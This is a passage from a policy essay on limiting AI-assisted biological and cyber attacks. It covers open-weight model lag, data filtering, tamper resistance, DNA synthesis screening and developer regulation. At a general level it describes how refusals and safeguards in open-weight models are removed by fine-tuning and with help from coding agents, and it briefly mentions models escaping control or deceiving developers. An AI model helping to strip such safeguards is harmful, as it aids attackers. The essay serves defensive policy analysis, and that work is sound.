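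These dates are rough. The lag on a general index may differ from the lag on the specific ability an attacker needs. For example, an open-weight developer that concentrated on coding might catch up sooner in cyber than in biology. The lag would also grow if the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. At that rate, an open-weight model four to seven months behind could complete tasks 55% to 71% as long as the leading model could (2^(−7/8) and 2^(−4/8)). If the length doubled every four months, the range would be 30% to 50%.

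In cyber, a software company that gets Mythos 5 in June can use this time to find and fix many of the flaws in its software before attackers have a similar model. By then the company may have an even better model, so attackers would be trying to break into software that defenders have already checked with a stronger model than theirs. This helps only where people install the fixes, so a small business that updates its systems once a year gains almost nothing from a six-month delay.

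The same four-month delay helps less in biology. A pathogen that a novice could make with Mythos 5 would be just as dangerous if made with an open-weight model in January, even if defenders had a better model by then. RAND (2026) warns that some safeguards in its biosecurity strategy will take years to build. Four months is far too short to build them, so access limits in biology need either a longer lag or open-weight models that lack the dangerous abilities.

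### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about dangerous subjects by filtering texts about them out of its training data. Refusal training instead leaves that knowledge in the model and teaches the model to withhold it, which is one reason this training is so easy to undo.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained the models from scratch without texts related to biological threats, then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which developers apply to finished models, failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks.

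The result is encouraging because the filter affected ordinary users so little. It is less impressive when measured by the price of an attack. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps cost about $200. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000. Few petty criminals could afford that, but one person could pay it and give the altered model away. The post warns that nobody knows how the number of steps would change in larger models, so the true figure could be far higher or lower.

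*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering in models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, which scientists use to study and design proteins. After filtering out data on viruses, the researchers could restore almost all of the lost ability by fine-tuning on the removed data, though larger models required more computing. They note that an attacker would also need a suitable dataset and the skill to use it, which some people lack.

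Filtering may also remove less than it appears to. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, worked with SecureBio and several universities to study open-weight biology models whose developers had left out data on dangerous pathogens. They found that some harmful knowledge could persist in the models and that common techniques could recover it.

A model that lacks the knowledge can still look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as an unsolved problem, because a user can connect an open-weight model to a search engine and remove any filter on the results.

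It may not entirely defeat the purpose of filtering. Human specialists are better than beginners at finding answers in their own field, and a model without training in virology may similarly fail to find the right paper or notice that it is wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no known direct test of this in large models. Such a test would be very useful because novices have the most to gain from a model that can judge what it finds. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices had internet access but still chose the wrong materials.

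Filtering suits biology better than cyber. Relatively few people need a chatbot that knows how to work with dangerous viruses, so a developer can leave that knowledge out and still have a good general assistant. But breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what programmers pay for.

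### Making safeguards harder to remove

In tamper-resistant training, the developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning either fails to restore a dangerous ability or takes much longer to do so. Researchers usually measure success by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning the model withstands.

This measure tends to overstate a safeguard's strength, because it depends on which attacks the testers try. A safeguard that withstands thousands of steps of one kind of training may fail quickly against another. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes most safeguards as brittle once an attacker has the weights, and Guerra is unsure whether anyone will ever make a model that truly resists tampering. She adds that hosted models are not immune either, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder.

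Lack of skill may soon be only a small obstacle for attackers. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research institute GovAI, reports experiments in which language models made it easier to get around the safeguards of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. GovAI thinks the risk from the altered Evo 2 is probably low because other public models already outperform it. But the experiments weaken the argument that few people have the expertise to remove a safeguard, because a capable agent can supply much of that expertise, as it does for cyberattacks.

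### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so it has to assess before release what the model could do after someone has tampered with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Acting as the attacker, OpenAI trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises as an agent.

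The altered gpt-oss models did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold. In biology, they matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. These results gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for releasing gpt-oss, since people who wanted to misuse an open-weight model already had others about as good.

The results of a test like this can go out of date. Attackers may later find better training methods, more data or stronger tools to connect to the model, and the developer cannot respond by tightening its safeguards. Developers should therefore leave a larger safety margin for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. OpenAI's comparison with o3 was a start, but a fixed score does not provide a good margin if agent software doubles what the same weights can do.

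Few developers seem to do even this much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four standards for testing open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing the openness of a release on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety, with steps between fully closed and fully open. For example, a developer could offer a model as a hosted service for some months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. The developer would learn how people try to misuse the model while still able to respond.

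### Benefits and marginal risk

Open-weight models have several advantages. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine how it works, and users in poor or excluded countries can use it without anyone's approval. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, since its staff could analyse the break-in only because they had a model that nobody else controlled.

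Defenders of open models often argue that policymakers should judge a release by its marginal risk:

Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

If an equally capable model is already available to download, one more adds little risk, and banning it would give up its benefits for little gain in safety. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if necessary. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the NTIA report, considered whether such models could help non-experts with chemical and biological weapons. The NTIA's conclusion was reasonable at the time, when trials had found no clear uplift even from hosted models. It is a poor guide to 2026, because RAND now finds open-weight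 models comparable to the leading ones.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but small increases can add up over a series of releases, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total would rise by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). Each developer could also point to the others' models to justify its own. A government can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, such as a level of help to novices that no open-weight model may exceed, whatever else is available.

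The first model to cross such a limit matters far more than the ones that follow. The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses, with great uncertainty, that releasing them would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but still thinks the benefits would be larger, mainly because open models reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI. The author would not campaign for such a release, because the deaths would be a great harm and the benefits are uncertain.

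The guess of 100,000 is more than 60 times the minimum of 1,500 expected deaths a year implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Institute's estimate assumed only a high score on a virology test and covered a single year. Anyone who accepts a figure near 100,000 needs very good evidence for the benefits of open models. There is little evidence so far on how much they would reduce the risk of losing control.

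The case for openness in the companies' letter is fairly strong for cyber, because many of the people who defend software will never join a trusted access programme but can use an open-weight model immediately. In biology, a developer can filter out knowledge that few users need and keep most of the benefits of openness. Attackers can undo the filtering, but they have to find data, money or a skilled friend to do it. A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to publish can also wait, since it can publish later but cannot reverse publication.

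## Measures outside the model

If someone can download a capable model and remove its refusals, no developer can withhold the information it can provide. But a person planning a biological attack still needs materials, a cyber attacker still needs a poorly protected target, and both have to avoid being caught. Barriers at these points work whichever model the attacker used.

A barrier at one stage of the risk chain can cancel out a model's help at another. Suppose an open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of passing the planning stage from 0.3 to 0.9, which triples the chance that the whole attack succeeds. A control on materials that lowers the chance of obtaining them from 0.3 to 0.1 brings the overall chance back to where it started.

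### RAND's four lines of defence

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published by RAND in August 2026, combines nine measures. Steph Guerra, its lead author, told RAND (2026) in a podcast that this is because an attacker might get around any one of them. She describes three kinds of danger: AI may help people acquire biological weapons, get past controls on materials, or design weapons that do not exist in nature.

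Guerra told RAND that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not slow down a sophisticated state. Guerra said that early detection and attribution (working out who was responsible) might deter such a state.

| Line of defence | Lone actor | State weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to information, through model safeguards and managed access | Might stop the attempt | Little effect alone |
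| Limit access to materials, through screening of DNA orders | Might stop someone who has to buy from a supplier | Probably little effect |
| Detect misuse early, through real-time monitoring | Might interrupt the project | Might deter it |
| Respond quickly and identify the attacker | Limits the damage, but may not deter | Might deter it |

As with insiders, deterrence works poorly on lone actors who expect to die, whereas a government has much more to lose if others identify it as the attacker. Attribution may also fail. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US advisory group, does not think the country is fully ready to identify who is behind the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

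A fast response still helps when deterrence fails, because a vaccine protects people whether the outbreak came from a state, a lone attacker or nature. Potential attackers may also have less reason to try if they expect the damage to be small. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes a national strategy based on this idea.

RAND's strategy concerns events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so such an event would cause at least roughly 70 million, or 700 times the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. A person with little training is far more likely to attempt something smaller, such as a poisoning. The four lines of defence are still relevant to smaller attacks, but the best division of money between them may differ.

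*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also recommends enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, improving disease surveillance and strengthening attribution, along with several measures for AI models.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA or RNA from companies that make it to a sequence they submit. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make something dangerous and actually making it. A model can help someone design a sequence or choose a method, but it cannot supply the physical material.

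To screen an order, the supplier first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and what they intend to do before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes as the head of a supplier that does both checks.

The customer check makes screening particularly useful against low-resource actors. A virologist at a university can usually explain an order and name a biosafety officer who will confirm it, while a novice working alone has nobody to vouch for them. The check is weaker against a trained insider whose institution does work that would explain the order. Suppliers also have more time than AI developers do. A chatbot's classifier has to decide almost instantly, but customers expect to wait days for DNA, so they lose little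 if a person spends an hour checking the order.

Companies began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and many suppliers later adopted a common procedure through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

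Gammack calls this an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, so a company that skips it has a commercial advantage. This is why suppliers are asking to be regulated.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of US companies that make DNA also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies gave up little by signing, since the cost would fall mostly on DNA suppliers. The suppliers' signatures are stronger evidence that the rules are workable, although responsible suppliers would also benefit if their competitors had the same costs.

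### The US rules of November 2026

On 5 November, the White House issued the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It replaced a framework from 2024 and came 15 months after the deadline that a presidential order had set. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what it requires. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative.)

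Anyone who receives federal money for life science research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. The government is phasing in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

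NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test both the software and the suppliers by posing as an attacker. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

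Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in Science, reports the views of three of them. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make it harder to misuse DNA but found some of its key terms vague. He also expects it to give institutions' biosafety officers a lot of extra work.

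The 2024 framework had already made buying from compliant suppliers a condition of federal funding, as the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, shows. The new policy is therefore less of a break with the past than Wang suggests in calling the earlier rules voluntary. But the government ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025, and the old system relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The important changes in the new policy are the independent testing and the penalties.

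The main criticism is that the policy binds only people who take federal research money. Low-resource actors do not have federal grants, so the rules can affect them only by changing how suppliers treat all customers. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen every order, which the policy encourages but does not require. Esvelt hopes they will, because that would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous material.

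NTI therefore wants Congress to extend verified screening to all suppliers. Bipartisan bills are before both chambers, and NTI recommends combining them into one that would give the Department of Commerce a year to issue binding rules. A law would also be harder to undo than the present executive policy, which a later administration can revise. NIST's duties under that policy depend on funding that Endy considers uncertain. Without enough money, NIST might be slower to certify suppliers or less thorough in the independent testing that is the policy's greatest improvement on the old framework.

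In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out targets for judging whether screening is working. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify worrying sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. The last target matters because a supplier could easily meet the others by refusing every unusual-looking order, which would harm research as an overcautious chatbot does.

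Screening also needs international agreement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep their American customers. ChinaTalk, which estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, wants screening on the agenda of US-China talks on AI. Screening would be a relatively easy subject for the two governments because neither would have to slow its AI companies and each could check fairly well whether the other was complying.

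Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that screening is necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic.

### Detecting and containing an outbreak

Early detection is valuable because an epidemic can grow exponentially. Suppose a disease starts with ten cases and the number doubles every five days. There would be 160 cases after 20 days and 2,560 after 40 days. Health officials who detected the disease on day 20 instead of day 40 would have one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with.

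In June, Anthropic (2026) published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US government. The framework recommends surveillance that can detect any pathogen, including ones nobody has listed in advance. It also calls for stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, measures to reduce airborne spread in buildings such as hospitals and schools, and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

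These measures do not depend on correctly predicting who will attack or with what. Several would also be worth their cost because they help in natural outbreaks, so even a government that doubts the forecasts of AI-enabled attacks could have good reason to adopt them. However, they take years to build, as Anthropic acknowledges.

AI can speed up some of this work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and the development of treatments. But designing a vaccine faster helps less if testing, manufacturing and distribution take as long as before.

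In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, and will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies.

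OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits may cost a company much less to supply than their stated value. They also cannot pay for a laboratory technician or a clinical trial, so the £300 million total overstates what the lab can spend freely.

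Depending on AI companies in this way would be a serious conflict of interest for an organisation that evaluated their models. This matters less here because the UK's AI Security Institute already does that work and the new lab will mainly use models for defence. The lab's wider remit includes preventing biological threats, but its initial projects would do more to reduce the harm from an attack than to stop one.

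### Repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it

Cyber defence has no equivalent of a DNA supplier, because attackers need no physical material that someone could refuse to sell, so defenders have to fix the weaknesses in their systems. RAND's warning about novices using AI agents concerned unpatched systems, so prompt patching would counter the threat best supported by evidence.

Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a company takes 30 days to install the repair. The company is exposed for 10 days. If an AI agent let attackers do the work in one day, the company would be exposed for 29 days. Halving its repair time to 15 days would still leave it exposed for 14 days, four more than before attackers had the agent.

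Finding software flaws sooner helps only if someone has time to repair them. If a group of programmers can repair 100 flaws a month and models start finding 1,000, the backlog grows by 900 every month. Anthropic considers the current system for reporting and repairing flaws too small for the number that models can now find. It proposes funding government agencies and other coordinating bodies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports, with a response in under seven days. It also wants AI tools to help write and test the repairs.

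Early access to strong models lets defenders start on this backlog before attackers have the same capability. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak both give vetted users early access. Anthropic also asks governments to help design the vetting so that large numbers of defenders can take part, which would be a considerable improvement on programmes that mostly reach large companies.

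The organisations that most need help may not have anyone to use such a model. Anthropic proposes government-funded engineers and shared security centres for water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals. It wants them to start by keeping a list of all their equipment, installing security fixes promptly and disconnecting industrial controls from the internet where possible. Starting with these basics is sensible, since an advanced model adds little to the security of a hospital that doesn't know which computers it owns. The proposal does not cover local businesses that a petty criminal might try to extort. They would depend more on software that updates itself.

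Some old equipment can no longer be repaired. Anthropic recommends a funded programme to replace it in critical infrastructure, starting where a failure would do the most damage. It also recommends a reserve of spare parts for electricity and water operators, which would not prevent an attack but could shorten power and water outages.

It is also safer for defenders to judge an intrusion by what it has reached, such as customer records or a second machine, than by how expert the intruder seems. A security team might once have treated clumsy mistakes as the sign of a beginner who would not get far, but an AI agent can now do competent technical work for that beginner.

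Anthropic's proposal to design networks "for breach" follows the same principle. Defenders would expect intruders to get in and would use barriers inside the network to stop them from moving around. Anthropic also wants AI systems that detect and repair break-ins within minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. A team that reviews its alarms the next morning would respond too late to agents as fast as those in RAND's retest.

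### Are defenders keeping pace?

There is little public evidence on whether cyber defenders are keeping pace, partly because most tests of agents involve no security team. GPT-6 Astra improved much more at breaking in than at evading detection, which suggests that security has weakened less at organisations able to watch for intruders than at those that rely on keeping them out. Anthropic plausibly claims that models find flaws faster than people can repair them, but its proposals include no figures for the backlog.

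According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the 2025 RAND report *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* concluded that attackers have the advantage in biology. The post points out that cyber attackers have a similar advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. But cyber defenders can recover faster. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before the public can receive it. Biological defences therefore need to be in place before an attack.

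### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among these risks.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

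Anthropic proposes stricter rules for the United States. They would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test for biological and cyber risks, publish a risk report every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. Within six months after the law passes, it would also have to engage an independent evaluator who could publish disagreements with the developer's conclusions.

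Anthropic supports penalties for false statements but is less definite about whether a government should be able to block a dangerous model. It offers several options, including one that would require an agency to persuade a court before blocking a model. The company already publishes risk reports and pays for outside reviews, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that does neither. Independent evaluation can still be a good idea, but this advantage is a reason to examine the details carefully.

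The financial thresholds could leave out a developer that has little revenue and a modest budget but publishes a very capable open-weight model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. There is a strong case for introducing one sooner, because a low-resource actor can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection.

The proposed definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers stolen or maliciously altered models, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. It would not cover a user who obtained accurate instructions for a biological weapon but had not yet hurt anyone, so the rule would not have required OpenAI to report the people who asked ChatGPT such questions.

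DNA suppliers will have a stricter duty under the new US policy, which requires verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers to report concerns they cannot resolve. For AI companies, Anthropic instead proposes legal protection for sharing threat intelligence with the government and one another. A duty to report every alarm would be a mistake, because most are false. But a developer that has reviewed an account and banned the user for seeking a biological weapon has much stronger evidence than a single alarm. A duty to report those cases would give investigators a chance to find out whether the person also has materials.
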